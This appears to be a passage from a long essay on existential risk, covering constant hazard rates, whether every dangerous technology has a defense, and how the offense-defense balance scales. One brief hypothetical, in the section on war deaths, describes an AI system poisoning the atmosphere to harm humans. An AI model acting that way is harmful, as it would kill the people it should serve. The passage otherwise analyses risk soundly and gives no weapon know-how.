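A constant hazard rate also affects the value of reducing the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that two popular views conflict. Existential risk pessimism holds that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is very high, say 20 percent. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways of reducing this risk have astronomical value. People usually assume that pessimism supports the thesis, because a likely danger is more worth preventing than an unlikely one.

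Thorstad starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r)/r

The expected value of the future is v, the value of one century, times the expected number of centuries that civilization survives. That number is the area under civilization's survival curve, as Sandberg notes in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017). If the risk r is constant at 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4v, compared with 999v if r is 0.1 percent.

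Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a risk of 20 percent is worth as much as halving a risk of 2 percent, because the higher risk leaves more to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. If risk is instead reduced by a fixed number of percentage points, the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, since removing one point is worth 0.01v/r.

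Even under several more generous assumptions, a high risk per century limits the value of reducing it. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when r is 20 percent, and 50 times its value when r is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 times the present century's value, so faster growth widens the gap between the high-risk and low-risk cases. Reducing the risk in every century at once doesn't help much either. With r at 20 percent, a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45 centuries, because a 2 percent risk still ends civilization fairly soon.

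The pessimist can still place a high value on reducing risk if there is a time of perils, in which the risk is high for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. The 10 percent cut is then valuable mainly because it makes civilization more likely to reach the safe period. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1 percent instead, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries, and if the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, it is worth only 0.1, whatever the later risk. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on survival, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

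### Reasons to expect a steep fall

Thorstad thinks pessimists have trouble explaining why the risk would fall. They believe it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still, so by their own reasoning the risk should rise. Technological maturity answers part of this objection, since technology would stop becoming more powerful, but that would only stop the risk from rising. If the risk then stayed at 20 percent a century, civilization would still be likely to end within about 300 years.

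Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains in enough detail why this would happen or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's population already has reason to care about 5 percent of the victims, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much reason to care about safety, well short of what the pessimist needs. He is also doubtful about patience, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

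The argument about unity is incomplete, because unity could also eliminate some dangers that come from rivalry between countries. Two states that each fear a first strike from the other would lose that reason to fight if they became one state, even if neither came to care more about future generations. Unity would do much less to prevent an attack by a lone fanatic with a virus.

Risk might also fall because richer societies spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues using an economic model of growth and risk. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. Equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing such equipment would be a bad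 idea. Finally, the model assumes that a society allocates its resources optimally, but actual countries have an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

Settling other planets could reduce the risk of extinction fast enough if each planet's risk were independent. If every planet had a 20 percent risk each century, the chance of losing two in the same century would be 4 percent, and of losing three 0.8 percent. A civilization that added one planet per century, and resettled any planet it lost, would have about a 76 percent chance of lasting forever. Thorstad objects that the risks wouldn't be independent. Settlement protects people against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks like these are a very small part of the total, which Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 this century. Someone who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably also get it to Mars. The distances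 between stars might give more protection, but Thorstad expects settling other star systems to take many millennia, too long for a civilization that faces a 20 percent risk every century.

He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perilous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This is a large omission, since many pessimists expect AI to change the risk more than anything else. He says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper.

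### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. His critics reply that they don't need to be conclusive, because even a modest chance that the risk falls close to zero keeps the expected stakes very large. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, makes this argument. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will be 20 percent per century for two centuries and then one in a million per century. In that scenario, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries, so the 1 percent chance alone makes the cut worth 160 centuries. The scenario would outweigh the direct benefit to this century at any probability above about 1 in 160,000.

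This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from "inconclusive" that the time of perils can be ignored, but it doesn't establish the 1 percent. People can describe any number of futures with enormous stakes, and they can't give each a 1 percent chance. At least one reason to take this future more seriously than most is that nearly everyone wants to avoid mass death and many people will work to prevent it. But people also wanted to avoid it throughout the twentieth century, and they still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

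*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum reply, points out that even if the hazard rate is constant, nobody knows what it is. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks is at least ten times too high. Suppose that 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of the chances under each rate. That chance is almost zero under Stern's rate and 37 percent under Ng's, so the average is about 18 percent. Averaging the rates instead, to 0.055 percent, would wrongly give 0.4 percent. Over long periods, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

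Uncertainty about the hazard rate therefore makes a long future more likely than the average rate suggests, and it raises the value of cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points. It doesn't change Thorstad's result that a proportional cut is worth fv at any constant rate. It also doesn't reduce the actual risk. If the true rate is 0.1 percent a year, civilization will probably be gone within 700 years.

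Thorstad's two-level model also makes the required fall in risk look more abrupt than it has to be. If the hazard rate starts at 20 percent and falls as 1/t, survival forever is impossible, and the chance of lasting a billion years is only 3 percent. But a 10 percent cut in the risk in century 1 would still add about 10,000 expected centuries over that billion years, because even a small chance of such a long future adds many centuries to the average. Reducing risk can thus be extremely valuable even in a world that fails the condition for lasting survival. Thorstad could fairly ask what would keep the hazard rate falling for so long. An end to dangerous discoveries wouldn't be enough, because people would have to keep finding better protection against the old dangers.

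## Does every dangerous technology have a defense?

People can keep improving their protection against old dangers only if better protection is possible. In a 2022 essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that every danger probably has an antidote. He assumes that a technologically mature civilization would be safe, even if it had discovered all possible technologies at once, and that the danger comes from discovering some of them in the wrong order.

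### Pairing dangers with antidotes

Like Nielsen, Tabarrok thinks a technology's danger depends on what other technologies exist. A terrorist's pathogen does far less harm if people have cheap vaccines, good masks or genetically strengthened immune systems. He thinks there might be defenses even against Bostrom's easy nukes, bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. People could build blast-resistant buildings, or use the same nuclear energy to power vehicles that let them live far apart.

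He then imagines pairing each black ball in the urn with a different white ball that disarms it. He estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, so he finds it almost certain that there are enough white balls to disarm every black one.

The pairing is stricter than it has to be, since one antidote can deal with many dangers. Safety only requires that every danger has at least one antidote, but counting white balls can't show this, because their chances of being an antidote aren't independent. If 500 million harmless inventions each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of disarming a particular weapon, the chance that all of them failed would be about e^(−500), which is practically zero. But if the laws of physics rule out any defense against that weapon, all 500 million fail, and another 500 million would too. If there are 100 dangers, and each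 has a separate 1 percent chance of having no possible defense, the chance that all of them have antidotes is only about 37 percent, no matter how many white balls there are.

Tabarrok also argues that if maturity is stable, technology must have neutralized every danger by then. But stability is his premise, and someone who thinks that even one weapon has no defense can use the same reasoning to conclude that maturity isn't stable. In the discussion below his essay, Tabarrok admits that he can't disprove the existence of a technology incompatible with civilization in all circumstances, although the idea doesn't seem right to him.

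Like Bostrom, Tabarrok counts ideas about how to coordinate people as technologies, so a worldwide surveillance system could be the antidote to a weapon that nothing else can stop. This broad definition makes it easier to believe that every danger has an antidote, but makes that belief much less comforting. Tabarrok argues that such a surveillance system would probably increase existential risk.

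An antidote must also be affordable and in place before somebody uses the weapon. Tabarrok accepts the point about cost. He suggests that if a virus costs $5 per infection, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 per dose or a mask at 50 cents. He would define an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter a black ball that arrives at the same time, but this definition leaves out the time needed to deploy it. In one of his examples, a technology lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere, and the antidote is settling other planets. A commenter replied that even if both technologies arrived together, somebody could ruin the Earth's atmosphere before anyone had built a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere.

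Nuclear explosives are the hardest case for Tabarrok, because Bostrom suspects that no technology can protect against them. Living far apart would help. If everybody moved to towns of 10,000 people, the towns could be spaced so that one bomb could destroy only one of them. If the apocalyptic residual were one person in a million, or 8,000 people, and each of them destroyed one town, 80 million people would die. That is 1 percent of the world's population, far below the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as devastation. But if each attacker set off 15 bombs, the toll would reach 15 percent. Everybody would also have to abandon the cities before any attack, which hardly meets Bostrom's requirement that protection be "reasonably affordable".

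Still, the lack of a known defense is only weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen points out that an attack may come from one kind of expertise and the defense from another. His example is climate experts who understand global warming well but seem to know little about capturing carbon.

### One success is enough

A defense can exist and still fail too often. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. If a defense stops 99.9 percent of attacks, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed.

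*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that an attacker must get through all of their defenses. Both can be true, because there may be many targets, each with several layers of protection.

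A few more layers of defense can offset a large increase in attacks. If each layer independently lets through 10 percent of the attacks that reach it, five layers let through 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of 1,000 attacks succeeds is about 1 percent. With three more layers, the chance would still be about 1 percent against a million attacks.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If 1 attack in 1,000 exploits a flaw that all the layers share, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds is back to 63 percent, and adding layers with the same flaw won't reduce it. Defenders therefore need layers that work in different ways, and a clever attacker will look for any flaw the layers still share.

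One success is also enough only if a single incident can devastate civilization. That may be true of a pathogen, but easy nukes would do so only if hundreds of people used them. Redundancy can raise the number of successes an attacker needs. For example, if a library keeps copies of its records in ten countries, an attacker must destroy all ten to erase them. Redundancy of this kind can't protect human lives, because people can't currently be backed up.

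### Breaking and building

Destroying something is usually easier than making it. Only a few of the ways to arrange a pile of bricks make a house, so almost any large disturbance to a house will destroy it. This would still be true at technological maturity, so it is one of the better reasons to expect attackers to have a lasting advantage.

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or surviving it, not with the cost of building what is attacked. The forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of invading a mountainous country. The balance depends on the invader's spending on vehicles, soldiers and supply lines relative to the defender's spending on troops, trenches and fortifications. The cost of building the country's towns is irrelevant. The ratio would be different for a country of open plains,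 so there is no single offense-defense balance. Lohn also doubts that anyone could usefully define one, and mentions that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by six orders of magnitude.

In land warfare, the defender has usually had the advantage. Lohn cites the rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one, though he notes that the rule doesn't always hold. So attacking isn't always easier than defending, but this is poor evidence about the apocalyptic residual, because an invader usually wants to capture territory and hold it, which is much harder than destroying it.

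In a later post, *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, Tabarrok uses war deaths per person to argue that the balance has stayed stable through large changes in technology. A commenter objects that people can only look back on a history in which civilization didn't collapse, so they would never find a fatal change in their records. Counting more centuries of the same kind would add nothing to the evidence.

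Most of that history also consists of wars between states that wanted to survive. The reply *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that states tend to copy each other's weapons, so a state that gains an offensive advantage should expect to face the same weapons before long and has a reason to work on defenses too. But an attacker might not share the defender's weaknesses. The reply gives the example of an AI system that poisons the atmosphere. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed environments, while the AI would need no protection because it doesn't breathe. An attacker who is willing to die has a similar advantage, since he doesn't need to spend anything on defense.

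### Choosing the time and the target

Attackers can wait until the guards are tired and pick the least protected place, so defenders have to be ready everywhere, all the time. This advantage would also persist at technological maturity, because no technology can make attackers announce their plans.

However, preparing an attack takes time, during which defenders may notice it. Suppose they have a 1 percent chance per day of detecting a group building a weapon. A group that needs a year has only about a 2.5 percent chance of finishing undetected, while someone who needs a single afternoon has a 99 percent chance. If all 8,000 members of the apocalyptic residual somehow found each other and formed 1,600 teams of five, each needing a year to build a small nuclear bomb, about 40 teams would finish. Civilization could probably survive 40 small nuclear explosions, but not 40 releases of the pathogen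 Bostrom imagines.

The estimate overstates the defenders' chances because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch the group. A group that hides well at first will probably continue to hide well.

Defenders can also control the materials. Nielsen notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty controls the distribution of plutonium oxide. An attacker who can't get plutonium gains little from choosing his target. Bostrom considers controlling materials a great way to reduce some threats, but it doesn't work when the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass and batteries, or when too much of the economy needs them.

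Scarcity may not last, either. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because a method that needed less energy or a smaller factory would make weapons-grade material easier to get. He says technological regress would be ideal here. A mature civilization would presumably know the easiest way to make every material, so scarcity would protect it only where even that method was difficult or could be easily detected.

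### Protecting everyone

An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may have to maintain their protection everywhere for as long as the weapon exists. But defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more money. One percent of world output is over $1 trillion a year, or more than $125 million for each of 8,000 potential attackers.

Nobody knows who the attackers are, so defenders must usually spread the money over everybody, which leaves about $125 a person. That could still be enough. If an attacker spends $10,000 to release a virus that spreads by itself, and a vaccine costs $1 per dose, vaccinating eight billion people would cost $8 billion. That is 800,000 times as much as the attack, but less than 0.01 percent of world output. A defense can therefore be affordable even when it costs far more than the attack. But if attackers could release 10,000 different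 viruses a year, vaccinating everybody separately against each one would cost $80 trillion, most of the world's output.

People who can afford defenses may still not pay for them. Nielsen argues that markets undersupply safety because much of it is a public good, meaning that it protects people whether or not they paid for it. He mentions taxing technologies for the harm they do to others as the classic remedy. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* is more optimistic, and compares fears that the balance will be massively upset to the failed predictions that declining oil production would bring down civilization. An oil shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find more oil or use less of it. Successful attacks would likewise give people a reason to pay for defenses, but only if the early attacks left enough people alive to respond.

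Protection also doesn't have to reach everyone. If a defense saves the people who have it, covering 90 percent of the population is enough to keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. Preventing the attack requires much more complete coverage. Bostrom argues that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to stop its citizens from using it.

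### Blocking, surviving and recovering

A defense can work in three ways. Blocking stops an attack before it does damage. Surviving means the attack does some damage but civilization carries on. Recovering means civilization collapses, or nearly does, and people rebuild it.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, make a similar division for extinction risks. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then a product:

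chance of extinction = chance that a catastrophe starts × chance that it becomes global if it starts × chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global

If these chances are 10, 20 and 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. The forum entry *Defense in depth* explains that halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction, so cutting the last from 5 to 2.5 percent helps as much as cutting the first from 10 to 5. A civilization that is bad at blocking attacks could therefore make up for it by lowering the other chances.

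Nielsen's example of fire also shows that people can be secure against something they can't prevent. Anybody can buy matches, and no city can reliably stop an arsonist from lighting one. In 1666 a fire that began in a bakery destroyed most of the old City of London. Londoners rebuilt in brick and stone, and cities later got better at putting fires out. Fires still start every day, and some kill people, but a single fire now rarely destroys a large city.

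This worked because a fire needs fuel to spread, and people could change what their cities were made of. A nuclear bomb releases its energy almost at once, so there is no time to contain the explosion, although people can limit the damage by living further apart. A virus is more like fire, since it has to spread from person to person.

Recovery gives weaker protection. Rebuilding within a decade could keep an economic collapse below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it can't undo a death toll of 15 percent. Recovery matters more for avoiding extinction or permanent collapse, but the survivors would still face the weapon that caused the collapse. If they had a 90 percent chance of recovering from each collapse, their chance of recovering from ten in a row would be about 35 percent. To improve those odds, they would have to rebuild in a way that made the next attack less destructive,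 as the Londoners did.

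## Does growing investment on both sides end up favoring the defender?

A defense that is too weak today might hold if people spent ten times as much on it, but attackers can spend ten times as much too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides' investments grow together. For the two kinds of conflict they modeled in detail, they concluded that this growth favors attackers at first but eventually favors defenders. If that were true of every danger, a civilization could become safe by becoming rich enough, even if nobody invented a new kind of defense.

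### Measuring the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with what economists call a contest success function:

expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

The offense-defense balance can be measured in two ways. The first is the ratio of the defender's investment to the smallest attacking investment that would achieve a chosen level of success. The second is how well the attacker does when the ratio between the two investments is fixed, for example at one to one. Investment can mean dollars, soldiers or hours of work, and success can mean territory captured, computers broken into, or the chance of winning. The balance "scales" if either measure changes as investments grow.

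Some older definitions of the offense-defense balance ruled out the possibility that growing investment on both sides favors the defender. They treated the balance as a constant ratio, such as 3:1, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so finishing it more than doubles the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, at least partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

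### Gaps and saturation

Their model of an invasion works the same way. Suppose a border has 10 points where an attacker could cross, and at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at any one of them. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at the point of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many soldiers as possible at a few points.

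| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

When both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first, because surprise lets it heavily outnumber the defender at the points it chooses. But only so many soldiers can fit along the border, so the defender eventually has enough everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They illustrate it with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies' deception forced the Germans to guard many possible landing sites. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily.

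### A hundred flaws

Their other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. It assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any given flaw, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. A flaw is open to attack if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p), so the expected number of open flaws is 100p(1 − p).

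| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected open flaws | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

The expected number of open flaws peaks when each side finds half of them, and then falls. But if an attacker needs only one, as with some of the dangers in the previous section, what matters is the chance that at least one is open. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, that chance is still about 63 percent, the same as when both find 1 percent. Growing investment does eventually favor the defender, but much later than it would if only the expected number mattered.

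If each unit of effort finds the same fraction of the flaws that are still hidden, going from 99 to 99.99 percent of flaws found takes only as much effort as finding the first 99 percent. In practice, the last flaws may be unusually well hidden, and nobody knows in advance how many there are.

Defenders may also be able to invest far more than their attackers, a case that Garfinkel and Dafoe's even ratio leaves out. If the defender finds 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker only 10 percent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed falls to about 10 percent. If both sides used similar tools, that would also help the defender, because the attacker would tend to find flaws the defender had already patched. How quickly people find flaws in real software is a separate empirical question.

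### Missiles, drones and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

1. Full protection of a weak point stops almost any attack on it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point that is poorly protected.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

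They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. In a standard model, a ship fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile, and the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose that P is 70 percent, Q is 100 percent, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. About 0.9 of 10 missiles will hit, and about 9 of 100. If both sides keep growing in proportion, the number of hits grows with them and never turns down. It would turn down only if the ship could fill the air with so many interceptors that no path was left open, and long before that the interceptors would start getting in one another's way.

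Swarms of defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover in one region, coordinate their movements closely, and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might close off the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. The kind of attack they discuss is speculative, and they note that guns or other weapons might matter more than defensive swarms.

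The paper leaves attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. These threats matter more to the survival of civilization than aircraft carriers do, and the four conditions give at least a rough idea of what to look for. Very good air filters in every room could satisfy the first two conditions for airborne viruses, but a separate vaccine for each possible virus would probably fail the second. Defense against a nuclear bomb that has already gone off next to a city fails the first condition, because nobody knows how to protect the city at any price, so growing investment gives the attacker more bombs without improving the defense.

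*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a biological example of the same difficulty. Even a very capable system for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed using a weaker system.

### Quantity at technological maturity

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can shift the balance between offense and defense. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change how an existing form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did for invasions. Or it can increase the amount each side invests, by making people richer or weapons cheaper. At technological maturity, important changes of the first two kinds would mostly have stopped, and the amount each side invests would be the main thing that still varied.

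That helps the hopeful view in one respect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growth in existing forces is easier to forecast than the arrival of new ones, because people learn to use a new weapon partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire already favored defense. A mature civilization would have had plenty of time to learn this about its own weapons. If its dangers all met the four conditions, it could work out how much protection it needed and buy it.

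But maturity would also take away the technological lead over attackers that defenders often rely on. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that the offense-defense balance may be especially decisive as a field nears a performance ceiling, since nobody can then count on being ahead. Where attackers have the advantage at the ceiling, defenders could only hope to outspend them, and for some dangers that wouldn't be enough.

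### When defenders fall behind

The pattern depends on a fixed set of weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a bound for AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. Suppose there are N weaknesses, each one still open has at least a probability ε of being found in every round of testing, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any weakness remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 100 weaknesses and an ε of 10 percent, 93 rounds are enough for a 99 percent chance of having repaired them all.

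Defenders can eventually repair every weakness and still never be safe if new ones keep appearing. For example, if one appears each morning and somebody repairs it the next morning, no weakness lasts more than a day, but one is always open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a model in which new weaknesses keep arriving and each attracts a growing crowd of attackers until defenders patch it. The expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. An end to important inventions would help if people also stopped creating new weaknesses with old technology.

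Adding defenses can also give attackers more targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can improve their attacks or degrade existing defenses. The more defenses there are, the more attackers gain by degrading them. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose that advantage as it invests more, the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Their first condition assumes that a fully protected point stays protected, which may not hold for defenses that an attacker can bribe, trick or switch off.

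Defenses against one enemy can even help another. The forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. One of its neighbors has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. With the walls in place, the neighbor no longer has that reason to hold back.

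Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that arguments about scaling assume defenders will make the necessary investment. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Companies tend to spend much more after an attack succeeds, which is reasonable for stolen passwords but too late for an attack that kills most people.

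Enough defensive spending might make attackers give up before defenders have protected everything. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who at first matches the defender's growing investment, then cuts back, and finally stops when attacking is no longer profitable. But the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, aren't seeking profit, so they would not stop for that reason.

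### War deaths since 1400

In *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, Tabarrok looks to history for a simpler answer than these theories give. His graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013 shows large changes from year to year but almost no long-run trend, although soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He makes much the same argument about computers. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but hacking has neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defenses. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

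Tabarrok explains this partly by pointing out that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier helps and harms the same people. He also expects spending to adjust until the balance is roughly restored. When accurate rifles made it possible to shoot a president from half a kilometer away, the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than losing its carriers. This kind of adjustment is possible only after attacks that people survive.

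Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that war deaths don't measure the balance. A strong defensive advantage can make wars longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. Territory isn't a much better measure, because large states also depend on roads, writing and tax collectors. His more important point is that a temporary advantage can be enough, because a later recovery in the balance doesn't help a people that an invader has already wiped out.

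O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars have become more destructive. A commenter answered that later wars mainly involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population by the commenter's figure, but hardly affected the world total. Another commenter doubted there was any clear statistical trend, and O'Keefe said this moved him away from his original claim.

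Tabarrok's graph looks steady partly because, as a commenter on his post pointed out, it has a logarithmic scale. The death rate moves over several orders of magnitude, and the commenter would be unhappy to see pandemic deaths rise by four orders of magnitude before returning to equilibrium. The commenter guessed that the rate comes back down because people tend to give up after a certain share have died, whatever the cause. If so, this tendency would restrain a government fighting over a province but not someone who wants to kill everyone.

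Even without these problems, we could learn little about a single fatal event from an average over past wars. The peaks on the graph are around 100 deaths per 100,000 people in a year, or 0.1 percent of the population. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15 percent, 150 times as much, so the record contains no example of such an event. That absence isn't very reassuring. If every year had carried a 0.1 percent chance of devastation, the chance of seeing none from 1400 to 2013 would still have been 54 percent. And because nobody had weapons that could have caused it for most of that period, it makes more sense to count only the years from 1945 to 2013, which raises the chance of seeing none to about 93 percent.

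Even if the balance between states stays the same, the number of people one person can kill in an afternoon could rise greatly, as it did when repeating firearms replaced muskets.

### Does an easier attack mean more war?

Tabarrok infers the offense-defense balance from death rates, which assumes that easier attacks lead to more killing. Political scientists disagree about that. In a 1997 draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon found that European wars were rarer when attackers had the greater advantage. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were frequent and often dragged on for years without a decisive result, which he takes as a sign that defense was stronger. Between 1815 and 1914, they were less frequent, shorter and more decisive. He suggests that a strong offense makes war riskier for rulers, who may lose their capital instead of a strip of borderland. If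 he is right, the balance could change greatly while the death rate stayed flat, because rulers would start fewer wars as attacking became easier.

Fearon also distinguishes the offense-defense balance from the balance of power. When one state learns to use a new weapon before its rivals, it may win by attacking even if the weapon would favor defense once every state had mastered it. So even if mature technology would favor defense, a civilization could still lose a war before reaching maturity.

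In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology only occasionally favors offense or defense. He also found that leaders' beliefs about the balance between the two had little effect on the likelihood of war. If so, a shift toward defense would do less for peace between states than its advocates hope. His conclusion applies much less to terrorism, which depends on whether a small group can get a weapon and whether anything stops it.

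A greater advantage for attackers might even make some wars less destructive. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The paper's 2024 version was an unreviewed preprint. Both states do best when defense is very strong, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. As attacking gets easier, they must spend more on deterrence, and eventually they fight. But once attackers have the advantage, increasing it further leads the states to put a smaller share of their resources into wars. Striking first then matters more than having a slightly larger army, so extra arms help less. Wars also end sooner because fewer become stalemates. The paper gives the example of the Qin conquest of China, which took nine years and ended more than two centuries of fighting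 between rival states.

They advise caution, partly because leaders have often expected a quick victory and ended up in a long, bloody war, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The model also assumes that the winner wants to rule what it conquers and can stop paying for arms once the loser is gone. Someone who releases a pathogen to kill everyone doesn't want to rule, and an easier attack would only make him more likely to succeed.

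## Do security flaws in software run out?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software conflict assumes that a program has a fixed number of flaws and that people eventually find them all. Software is the best place to check this because programmers keep old versions of their code, so researchers can often work out when a flaw appeared and how long it went unfixed. Nobody has similar records for dangerous technologies in general.

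A program whose code no longer changes is roughly like a civilization at technological maturity. Nobody adds features that could bring new flaws, so the question is how long the old flaws take to run out. Large programs seldom stop changing altogether, but big parts of them do, and researchers can follow those parts separately.

### How fast reliability can improve

The oldest theory is about ordinary failures, such as crashes. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on how unreliable a program can be after a period of use. They assumed that people use the program in the same way throughout, that fixing one flaw doesn't affect the others, and that programmers fix a flaw as soon as it causes a failure.

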